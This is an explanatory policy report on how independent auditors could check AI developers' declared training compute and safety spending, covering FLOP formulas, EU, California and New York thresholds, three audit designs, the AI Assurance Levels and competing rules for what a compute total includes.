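# Auditing AI developers' reported compute use and safety spending: which audit design fits

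## What do AI developers report about compute and safety spending?

AI developers, the companies that build large AI models, report two figures that matter in AI policy. One is how much computing power, or compute, they use. The other is how much money, staff time or compute they devote to safety, meaning research and testing intended to keep models from causing serious harm. A declaration is a developer's own statement of either figure. The developer calculates the figure from records that outsiders cannot see, and often chooses the definitions too. In other fields, independent auditors examine such figures and the records behind them. Several kinds of audit could do the same for AI developers, and the best one for a given figure depends on what the developer declared, to whom, and under what obligation.

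Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has reported figures for both compute and safety. In October 2026 it filed publicly to sell shares on the stock market. Its prospectus listed compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic also published an estimate, which no law required, that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. The estimate appeared in its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

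Investors rely on the compute figure because compute is Anthropic's largest expense, equal to 55 percent of its revenue in that half-year. But the public filing redacts the total of the company's future compute commitments, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes. Outside estimates of that total range from at least $518 billion to as much as $807 billion, partly because they count different things. Researchers provide some of the missing information. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

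Regulators care less about dollars than about how much computation went into a particular model, because that amount determines which legal duties apply to the model. The public, and the researchers and campaigners who debate whether AI development should slow down, look mostly at what share of a company's compute goes to safety, to making models more capable, and to serving customers.

### FLOP, chip-hours and utilisation

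Training a model means adjusting its numerical parameters through a very large number of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP the developer used to train it, under a stated rule for what counts. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second.

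Developers can work out the total from quantities that their systems record anyway. A chip-hour is one AI chip reserved or running for one hour; many sources write "GPU-hour", after the graphics processors that most developers use. Each chip has a peak arithmetic rate, which it never sustains in practice, since it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves. This gives

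training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak rate × utilisation.

A chip with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the right order of magnitude for recent AI chips, performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at 40 percent utilisation. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then needs about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten times as many chip-hours. Scheduling and billing records show chip-hours, but utilisation is usually an engineering estimate, and a given percentage error in it causes the same percentage error in the FLOP total calculated from those records.

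Converting an expense figure such as Anthropic's $8.95 billion into FLOP requires the price of a chip-hour and the split between uses, because developers use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. An investor who knows what a developer spends on compute may therefore still not know how much of it went into any one model.

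### Why laws use training compute

Legislators who wanted to regulate the most capable models needed a test that a company could apply to a model early, ideally before finishing it. Compute is available sooner than capability, which nobody can measure reliably until the model exists and which remains disputed even after it is measured. The recitals of the EU AI Act, the explanatory text at its head, treat training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A further recital, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, gives the practical reason: training takes long planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, so they can tell beforehand that a model will reach a threshold.

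The inference from compute to risk has two loose steps: more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more damage if it is misused or out of control. The first step weakens over time as training methods improve. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a consensus paper that *Science* published in 2024, estimated that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in one year would take 4 × 10^24 the next year and 1.6 × 10^24 the year after, well under a threshold fixed at the start. The second step is loose because the risk also depends on how well a developer guards and tests the model, which compute does not measure.

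The EU Act allows for some of this slippage. The Commission must amend the compute threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. It can also place a model in the Act's top class, models "with systemic risk", based on other criteria, including the number of parameters and the size of the data set. In making that decision, the Commission can use estimated cost, training time or energy use in place of a FLOP count, according to the annex text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. This matters for auditing because outsiders may be able to estimate those quantities without the developer's help.

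### Which rules make developers report a number

The EU rules come closest to requiring developers to report compute. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, reproduced in the compliance guide *EU AI Act*, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation up to date, but they have to give it to the Commission's AI Office only on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the computational resources used for training, for example the number of floating-point operations. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as one criterion for a general-purpose model, alongside what the model can generate, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

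The higher level starts at 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 of the AI Act (European Commission's consolidated text, July 2026) presumes that a model above this level has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties on evaluation, incident reporting and security. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that legislators set this threshold to capture the most advanced models, and reports that a handful of companies had models in this class at the time.

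A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the 10^25 compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notification to include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". When compute triggered the duty, that almost certainly means a compute figure and some basis for it. The developer may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class, but confidentiality rules cover the information developers provide under the extra duties, according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The public therefore learns which models crossed the threshold, but not necessarily by how much.

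California and New York use a higher threshold for a different purpose. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. According to the copy of the statute held as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report must include a website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the required contents do not include compute for either group.

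New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold and requires nearly the same report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). It adds a disclosure statement that large developers must file with the state, but that statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons (New York State Senate, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may require further information and write additional reporting rules, so New York could ask for compute totals later without passing another law.

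In both states, developers determine for themselves whether they have exceeded the 10^26 threshold that triggers the laws' duties. A company that counts 9 × 10^25 files nothing under these laws, so the state has no figure to check. The EU notification requirement has the same gap at 10^25, though the Commission can partly close it by requesting the technical documentation or by designating a model whose developer did not notify the Commission. California's legislature evidently saw the problem, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

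The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule that went further. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Department of Commerce to make companies report on the training of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

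### Safety spending

No law in force appears to require developers to declare what they spend on safety. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and the RAISE Act will do the same, but developers can comply with both without stating how much money or what share of their compute goes to safety. Securities filings have not provided these figures so far either. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, although it did warn that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff.

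The remaining sources are voluntary statements and proposals. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, which means making such systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In the best-known proposal, Bengio and colleagues asked large technology firms and public funding bodies to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to a list of technical research problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They argued that these problems would persist as models grow and needed dedicated work, and they cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety.

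The three percentages are not directly comparable because they are shares of different things. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge referred to a stock of compute fixed at one date, Anthropic's 6 percent estimate to the research compute it used in one week, and the one-third proposal to a research budget, which would normally include salaries. The categories also differ, since "ethical use" includes work that an alignment team would never do. Gan adds that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and what counts as safety spending is a large question in itself.

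Some proposals would make such figures comparable by having companies calculate them from the same kind of record. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its compute use in GPU-hours, label each entry by type of work, and publish a breakdown that separates capability research from everything else. Companies are not yet required to do this.

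### Inaccurate or incomplete

A report is accurate if its figures are right, and complete if it includes everything it should. Suppose a developer has used the 6.9 million chip-hours of the earlier example at 40 percent utilisation, which puts its model at the EU threshold. If it mistakenly enters 30 percent in the formula, the total comes out at 7.5 × 10^24, and the inaccurate declaration makes the model appear to be below the threshold. Suppose instead that the developer correctly calculates 9.5 × 10^24 for its main training run but leaves out another 10^24 used for fine-tuning and generating training data. The declaration is then incomplete, because the EU recitals count both activities. The true total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

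Omissions are harder for an auditor to find than errors. Checking each listed item against its records will expose a wrong utilisation figure, but not a run missing from the list. To find a missing run, the auditor has to start from other records, such as chip purchases, cloud bills or electricity use, and compare them with the declaration.

A developer near a legal threshold gains from reporting a low compute total, but developers usually have an incentive to overstate the share they spend on safety, because a high share looks good to almost everyone. A developer can inflate this share by inaccurately labelling ordinary product work as safety, or by omitting other work from the total. For example, if safety work takes 6 of 100 units of compute, the share is 6 percent. Omitting 20 units of other research raises it to 7.5 percent without any false entry under safety.

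Any of these can be an error, which is what auditors call an unintended misstatement, or fraud, which is deliberate, and both can produce the same number. Records of chip use may be enough to show that a total is wrong, but proving intent requires evidence of what people knew and decided, such as messages, instructions or altered logs. The law also treats the two differently. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Neither ban mentions compute totals.

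In a middle case that is probably common, a developer interprets a vague counting rule in its own favor every time and ends up below a threshold without reporting any number it believes to be false. Whether an auditor could call this misreporting depends on how precisely the rule was written beforehand.

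## How do the three kinds of audit differ?

In an audit, an independent party compares something with a set of rules and reports the result to people who could not easily check it themselves. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), a standard from the international organization of national audit offices, names three parties. The responsible party answers for the matter being audited, the auditor examines it, and the intended users are the people the report is written for. For a compute total, the responsible party is the developer, and the intended users might be the EU's AI Office, investors or the public.

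The developer calculates its total by applying a rule for what counts, which auditors call the criteria, to the computation that took place. The auditor gathers evidence, such as scheduling records and cloud bills, and judges whether the declared total is what the criteria would produce.

Much depends on the criteria used to judge the reported figures. Accounting firms in many countries check figures outside the financial statements under ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published as *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). Under this standard, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. According to INTOSAI's *Compliance Audit Standard* (2019), criteria are reliable if another auditor using them in the same circumstances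 would reach a consistent conclusion. A rule to "count all compute that contributed to the model" would probably fail this test, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether an abandoned experiment contributed. If nobody can fix the criteria, an auditor cannot accept the job as an assurance engagement under ISAE 3000 unless a law requires it.

### Assurance, materiality and agreed-upon procedures

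Auditors offer two standard levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor gives a positive opinion that the developer calculated the total in accordance with the criteria in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that they found nothing in the checks performed to suggest that the total is materially wrong.

For reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, the auditor has to understand the developer's internal controls over the figure and establish that they exist in practice, which takes more than asking the staff. For example, the developer might use software that labels every computing job with a project name. To rely on those labels, the auditor would also have to test whether the software applies them correctly. For limited assurance, the auditor can consider how the developer prepares the figure and focus the checks where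 errors are likely. But if something looks wrong, the auditor must keep checking until it is clear whether the figure is materially misstated.

Under attestation standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), accountants in the United States call a reasonable-assurance engagement an examination and a limited-assurance engagement a review. A third type of engagement, agreed-upon procedures, provides no assurance. The auditor performs specific checks that the client has agreed to and reports the factual results without an opinion, as Graduate School USA's *Types of Governmental Auditor Assignments* explains. An auditor might multiply the chip-hours in a developer's spreadsheet by the stated peak rate and utilisation, and report that the product matches the published total. That finding would be true even if the spreadsheet omitted half the training runs. Agreed-upon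 procedures are useful where nobody has settled the criteria yet, but a hurried reader can easily mistake the report for a clean audit.

Materiality is the size of error above which a declaration would mislead those who rely on it. Under ISAE 3000, an omission counts as a misstatement. Whether a misstatement is material depends on what users do with the figure. In the earlier example, leaving out 10^24 FLOP was material for the EU regulator because it kept the declared total below the threshold. If a developer declared 4.15 × 10^25 and left out the same 10^24, it would understate its total by about 2 percent, but the error would not move the total across any threshold in EU, Californian or New York law. The true total would have to be 2.4 times the declared one to reach the American threshold of 10^26. An auditor reporting only to those regulators could therefore accept a rough estimate of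 utilisation. But if a future agreement capped training runs at 4.2 × 10^25, the same omission would be material, because the true total would exceed the cap.

### Attestation-style compliance audits

In an attestation-style compliance audit, the developer first measures its own compute use or safety spending and declares the figure, either because a law requires it or because it wants to be believed. The auditor then tests whether the declared figure meets the criteria, using the developer's records, recalculations and, where possible, confirmation from outsiders such as cloud providers.

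Auditors decide how much to test by estimating risk. INTOSAI divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into inherent risk (the matter is prone to error), control risk (the organization's own checks fail to catch the error) and detection risk (the auditor's procedures miss it too). A common textbook version multiplies the three to get the overall risk. Suppose an auditor will accept a 5 percent chance of missing a material error, and puts inherent risk at 80 percent and control risk at 50 percent. Detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 percent. If the developer has no working controls, control risk is 100 percent and the limit falls to 6.25 percent, so the auditor has to test considerably more. The inputs are judgments, and nobody yet has a track record to base them on for compute totals.

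Few accountants can judge a utilisation estimate, so an audit team would need engineers as members or as outside experts. ISAE 3000 allows this, provided the auditor evaluates the expert's competence and objectivity and takes responsibility for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended the rules on external experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, which would include most future compute audits.

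The auditor's powers usually come from a contract with the developer. An auditor who cannot get the necessary evidence can qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw, but cannot search the premises. This makes the design weak against deliberate deception. INTOSAI says that an audit "is normally not designed to detect fraud", and that fraud is harder to detect than error because people may conceal it, fail to record transactions or lie to the auditor. An auditor could miss a training run, for example, if the developer never recorded it. The auditor can also miss anything the criteria leave out, and may accept a figure because it correctly follows a badly chosen rule.

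The EU has a comparable audit for large technology firms. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor reports on compliance with the Act's main duties and with any codes of conduct the company has joined. Under the European Commission's rules for these audits, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company must publish the report. If the opinion is not positive, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.

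One audited duty, which resembles a safety-spending declaration, requires the largest platforms to publish how many people they assign to content moderation, broken down by language. Other duties are much vaguer. For example, platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, so the auditor has to judge conduct that the company has not reported as a number. The first reports appeared in late 2024, and several contained negative conclusions on particular duties. Auditors paid by the companies were therefore willing to report failures, although the reports cannot show how many they overlooked.

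### Investigative audits

An investigative audit starts with a suspicion. Michigan's state auditor, for example, begins one after an allegation of fraud, waste or abuse, according to the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Understanding the Audit Process* (2026). For an AI developer, the trigger could be an employee's complaint, a leaked document or an electricity bill too large for the declared amount of training.

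The investigator wants to know what happened, who knew about it and whether they meant to mislead. An investigation doesn't require a declaration, since the developer may have broken a rule by failing to make one. The investigator reconstructs the events, and the true figure if it matters, from messages, interviews, payment records and traces of deleted or altered logs. Compliance auditors often generalize from a sample of records, whereas an investigator examines whatever bears on the allegation, which may mean reading everything that one team wrote in a particular week.

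Investigations usually require stronger powers. US inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can subpoena documents. They follow their joint council's separate standards for investigations, which cover planning, execution, reporting and the handling of information. INTOSAI leaves national audit offices free to investigate, but its auditing standards do not specifically cover such work. A private investigator hired by a developer's board can see only what the company agrees to hand over.

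The investigator's report contains findings of fact and may lead to a referral to prosecutors. It normally includes no opinion on whether the company's figures are right overall. An investigator who clears a developer of hiding one training run has not confirmed the developer's total compute use. The main weakness of this design is that an investigation starts only if someone outside the group responsible suspects something.

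### Performance audits

INTOSAI's *Performance Audit Standard* (2019) defines a performance audit as an examination of whether an activity follows the principles of economy, efficiency or effectiveness, and whether there is room for improvement. Economy means keeping the cost of resources down, efficiency means getting the most from them, and effectiveness means achieving the objective. For a safety team, an auditor would assess economy by examining what the developer paid for chips and staff, and efficiency by examining how much useful research they produced. Effectiveness is the hardest to assess, because the auditor must determine whether the work made the models safer.

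The audit can start from a legal mandate or from the auditor's own choice of topic. The auditor normally does the measuring and often has to develop the criteria as well. INTOSAI requires the auditor to discuss the criteria with the audited organization, but the auditor makes the final decision. Under the standard, an auditor can examine whether management systems work, whether the organization achieved its intended results, or what caused a known problem. A result-oriented audit is easiest when the intended results are clearly stated. If a developer has made only a vague promise, such as to "invest heavily in safety," the auditor might instead examine the management system, including how the company chooses safety projects and who acts on their findings.

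The evidence includes plans, project records, interviews and comparisons with similar organizations. National audit offices usually have a legal right to this material from public bodies, but private developers would have to grant access by contract unless a new law compelled them. The auditor reports findings, causes and recommendations. The report often contains no formal statement of assurance, so the auditor has to earn the reader's confidence by explaining how the evidence and criteria led to each conclusion.

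Performance auditors can spend months assessing whether money was well spent without testing every entry behind the total. Their criteria are also easier to dispute than a counting rule, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as good safety research. But some performance audits do test a headline figure, as the EU's auditors did with the share of the EU budget spent on climate action.

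| | Attestation-style compliance audit | Investigative audit | Performance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A declaration, required or voluntary | An allegation, incident or unexplained discrepancy | A mandate or the auditor's choice of topic |
| Question | Does the declaration meet the criteria? | What happened, who knew, and was it deliberate? | Did the organization use its resources economically, efficiently and effectively? |
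| Who measures | The developer; the auditor tests the result | The investigator | Normally the auditor |
| Main evidence | Records, controls, recalculation, outside confirmation | Messages, interviews, payment trails, altered logs | Plans, project records, interviews, comparisons |
| Usual powers | Access under a contract or law | Subpoenas for some public bodies; otherwise consent | Legal access to public bodies; otherwise consent |
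| Report | An opinion with reasonable or limited assurance | Findings of fact, sometimes a referral to prosecutors | Findings, causes and recommendations |
| What it typically misses | Well-concealed fraud; anything outside the criteria | Misreporting that nobody suspected | Errors in figures that the auditor did not test |
| Standards | ISAE 3000, AICPA attestation standards, INTOSAI's ISSAI 4000 | US inspectors general's standards for investigations | INTOSAI's ISSAI 3000, the US Yellow Book |

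### How one engagement can combine them

Each column of the table shows features that typically go together, but auditors can combine them differently. "Attestation" describes who does the measuring. The responsible party measures and the auditor checks, whereas in a direct engagement the auditor measures. "Compliance" and "performance" describe the question auditors try to answer. "Investigative" describes what prompted the work and the suspicion of intent behind it. According to INTOSAI, audits of financial statements are always attestation engagements and performance audits are normally direct, while a compliance audit can be either, or both at once.

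A regulator could order a direct compliance audit of compute, in which the auditor would calculate the total from the raw logs under the legal counting rule instead of testing the developer's total. This would take longer, but the auditor would no longer rely on the developer's calculation. A direct audit would not automatically protect against concealment, because the logs would still come from the developer.

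Two kinds of audit can also answer the same question. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the rules for auditing American government programs in the Yellow Book, whose latest revision, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits beginning on or after 15 December 2025. According to GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements*, an auditor can use either the attestation standards or the performance audit standards to check whether an organization's performance measures are reliable. A developer's declared share of spending on safety could be such a measure. Under the attestation standards, the auditor would most naturally give an opinion on the share, while the performance audit standards would also let the auditor explain why the developer's accounts produce a poor figure and recommend a better method.

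INTOSAI expressly allows combined audits. When auditors combine a compliance audit with an audit of financial statements, they should keep the two conclusions clearly separate. When different types of audit overlap and their priorities conflict, the main objective determines which standards apply. For an AI developer, it may make sense to start with a routine audit and follow it with an investigation if the auditor suspects fraud. Suppose an auditor testing a compute total finds that someone altered a log. Under INTOSAI's compliance standard, an auditor who identifies suspected fraud must respond in a way that fits the audit office's mandate and the circumstances, which could mean referring the matter to investigators with stronger powers. The investigators would then have a specific discrepancy to pursue, which they would not have had without the routine audit.

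### The AI Assurance Levels

Reasonable and limited assurance come from accounting. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of safety and security at leading developers. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, spends longer on the audit and takes less of what the company says on trust. The paper gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

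| Level | Duration and rough cost | Typical access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface; written statements from the company; key staff | Achievable now | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
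| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of training logs; compute allocation records; internal safety documents; staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models; detailed logs and compute accounting; any process or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with large investments | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs |
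| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware samples; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with large investments | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the most capable ones. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

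Brundage and colleagues write in a footnote that tracking a company's compute well enough to verify how it was used is technically challenging, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute use on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor sees compute allocation records but assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, and so cannot rule out a run missing from those records. Only the description of AAL-3 includes the sample conclusion that compute accounting confirms there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold would want that conclusion, but the paper describes AAL-3 as "(at least) very difficult today".

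This may be too pessimistic for an audit of compute alone. The AALs describe audits of a company's whole approach to safety and security, where the team must also test models, interview staff and review decisions. A team that spent the same million dollars on one FLOP total could examine scheduling, billing and purchasing records much more thoroughly. It could plausibly reach reasonable assurance that the declared runs add up, though a hidden run would still be difficult to find. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since several million dollars is less than a tenth of one percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Access that developers will accept and methods that work are scarcer.

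The levels measure the depth of an audit, and its design is a separate choice. An auditor could conduct a compliance audit at AAL-1 or AAL-3. At the top of the scale, though, routine auditing begins to resemble investigation, because the auditor assumes that the company may be lying and can inspect its sites at short notice.

### One declaration under each design

Suppose an invented developer publishes this sentence: "we used 4.15 × 10^25 FLOP and spent 18% of our research budget on safety".

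An attestation auditor could not audit the sentence as written, because it does not specify which model the FLOP belong to, which activities count, what period the budget covers or what the developer means by safety. The developer would first have to add criteria that settle these points. The auditor could then trace the FLOP total back to chip-hours and utilisation, and might conclude with reasonable assurance that it is correct in all material respects. The total is far enough from both legal thresholds that even a 10 percent error would not move it across either one.

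The 18 percent is harder to attest. If the criteria define safety spending as "work that makes our models safer", two auditors may classify the same project differently. If the criteria instead refer to a fixed list of projects, auditors will agree on the total, but the developer chose the list. If a sixth of the spending labelled safety was ordinary product work, the share falls from 18 to 15 percent. An auditor might reasonably give an opinion on the compute total and offer only agreed-upon procedures on the share, reporting that 18 percent matches the labels in the company's accounts. Readers would need to notice that the auditor's opinion covers only the compute total.

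An investigator would need a reason to doubt the sentence. If an engineer reported that managers had moved a large training run to a subsidiary's account to keep it out of the total, the investigator would look for the run, the instruction to move it and evidence that whoever signed the declaration knew. The investigator could then correct the FLOP total and conclude that the misreporting was intentional, but would learn nothing about the 18 percent unless the allegation, or something found along the way, also concerned the safety budget.

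A performance auditor would have little use for the FLOP total, except perhaps to compare the model's cost with that of similar models. The auditor would start with the 18 percent and ask what the developer wanted from the money, which projects received it, what they produced, and whether the findings led anyone to change a model or delay a release. If the auditor also tested the share, the report might conclude that the developer counted the 18 percent correctly but achieved little with the money, or that the true share was 12 percent but most of the work was good.

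## What should a compute total include?

The invented developer declared 4.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Another accountant could find no false entries in the same logs and still arrive at 1.015 × 10^26. The smaller total covers only the final training run. The larger one also includes abandoned runs, experiments, and the compute used to generate training data with other models. Each total is correct under a different rule about what to count. Until someone sets that rule, an auditor can check the developer's arithmetic but cannot confirm that the total is right.

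There are two standard ways to do the arithmetic, and developers can use them under any counting rule.

### Calculating from the hardware

The first method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation.

This is the earlier chip-hour formula with the chips and the time written separately. The invented developer used 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, at a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 percent utilisation. Multiplying these gives 4.15 × 10^25 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer can apply the formula to each period and add up the results.

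Utilisation is the least certain of the four inputs. If the chips achieved 30 percent, the total falls to 3.11 × 10^25, and at 50 percent it rises to 5.18 × 10^25, so an error of ten percentage points moves the total by a quarter. Regulators sometimes have to guess it too. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimates the compute of two existing models from their published chip-hours, assuming 50 percent utilisation for both.

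The peak rate can also cause errors, because a chip has a different one for each number format. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and many recent ones run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation the same whatever its precision, but the peak rate and the utilisation must refer to the same number format. On these chips, multiplying the 8-bit peak by a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak will roughly double the total.

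### Calculating from the model

The second method ignores the chips and starts from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The invented developer's model has 4 × 10^11 parameters and trained on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, which gives 4.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

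The formula counts a token every time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's annex trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the token count to use is about 10 trillion. An auditor who used the size of the data set would understate the total by a factor of 164.

The formula also assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. Multiplying by all of them can overstate the total many times over. The formula in the AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, used only the parameters active in each pass. The final version refers to the total number of parameters but offers the formula only for "some dense" models, meaning those that use every parameter for every token. In *Training Compute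 Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating compute and call for standard methods.

Developers often make their chips repeat some calculations during training because storing the intermediate results would take too much memory. If the invented developer repeated the whole first pass for every token, the multiplier would rise from 6 to 8 and the total to 5.44 × 10^25. The Commission leaves this recomputation out of the total. A utilisation figure from chip-monitoring software may include it, in which case the developer would have to subtract it.

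The developer's two results differ by less than 2 percent, and both are 4.1 × 10^25 when rounded to two significant figures, as the Commission asks for in a notification. This agreement is reassuring only if the developer measured utilisation independently, which an auditor should check before treating it as evidence. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation as the compute implied by the model's size and tokens, divided by the most the chips could have done in the same time. If the 40 percent was calculated this way, the hardware calculation just reproduces the compute figure used to derive it. Even two independent calculations of the final run cannot show whether the total should include anything else.

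### How exact must the total be?

The European Commission (2025) allows developers to use any estimation method, as long as they judge that the true total is within 30 percent of the figure they report. It also expects them to document their assumptions. The April draft had no overall margin, but presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5 percent.

For a declared 4.15 × 10^25, the margin runs from 2.9 to 5.4 × 10^25. This range would include the developer's actual total even if utilisation had been 30 or 50 percent. The whole range is well above the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the uncertainty makes no legal difference.

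The margin could matter for a smaller model. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 and the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, the estimate is within the margin, but the model is over the threshold and the developer has not notified anyone. The wording also leaves unclear whether a developer may choose a number near the bottom of its own range, which an auditor would need to know before starting work.

The Commission allows a wide margin because exact figures can be hard to obtain, for example when a developer estimates compute before training ends. An auditor working after the run can use actual running times and token counts, so it would be reasonable to hold an audited total to a tighter margin than a forecast.

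### What three counting rules include

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are the most detailed official rule. They state that they are not legally binding, but that they reflect how the Commission interprets the AI Act and will guide its enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

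The guidelines define the compute total in two ways. A developer counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters when deciding whether the model is general-purpose. When deciding whether it poses systemic risk, the developer counts "cumulative" compute, which includes more activities. A declaration under EU rules should therefore state which definition the developer used.

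The general rule for cumulative compute is to include everything that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". That rule alone would be too vague to audit, but the Commission makes it more usable with examples of what to count and what to leave out. It warns that the list may change.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, published in 2024 by an association of major AI companies, recommends counting fewer activities than the EU guidelines do and does not mention several of the disputed ones. The Forum's members have an interest in a narrow rule, because lower totals trigger fewer duties, but some of the brief's exclusions are sensible, and the Commission adopted similar ones.

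The third rule in the table is a deliberately broad illustration and does not come from any law. It counts all compute that went into developing the model, except compute used only to reduce risks to society. A regulator might write such a rule if it worried mainly about developers moving work out of the count.

| Activity | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
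| Final training run | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Discarded runs | Left out if only people learned from them | Left out | Counted |
| Experiments | Left out if only people learned from them | Left out if they are discarded versions or branches; others not mentioned | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Counted |
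| Training a teacher model | Left out | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Models obtained from others | Counted if their weights become part of the new model | Counted if developers combine several models and train them further | Counted |
| Safety testing | Left out if purely diagnostic | Not mentioned | Left out if done only to reduce risks to society |
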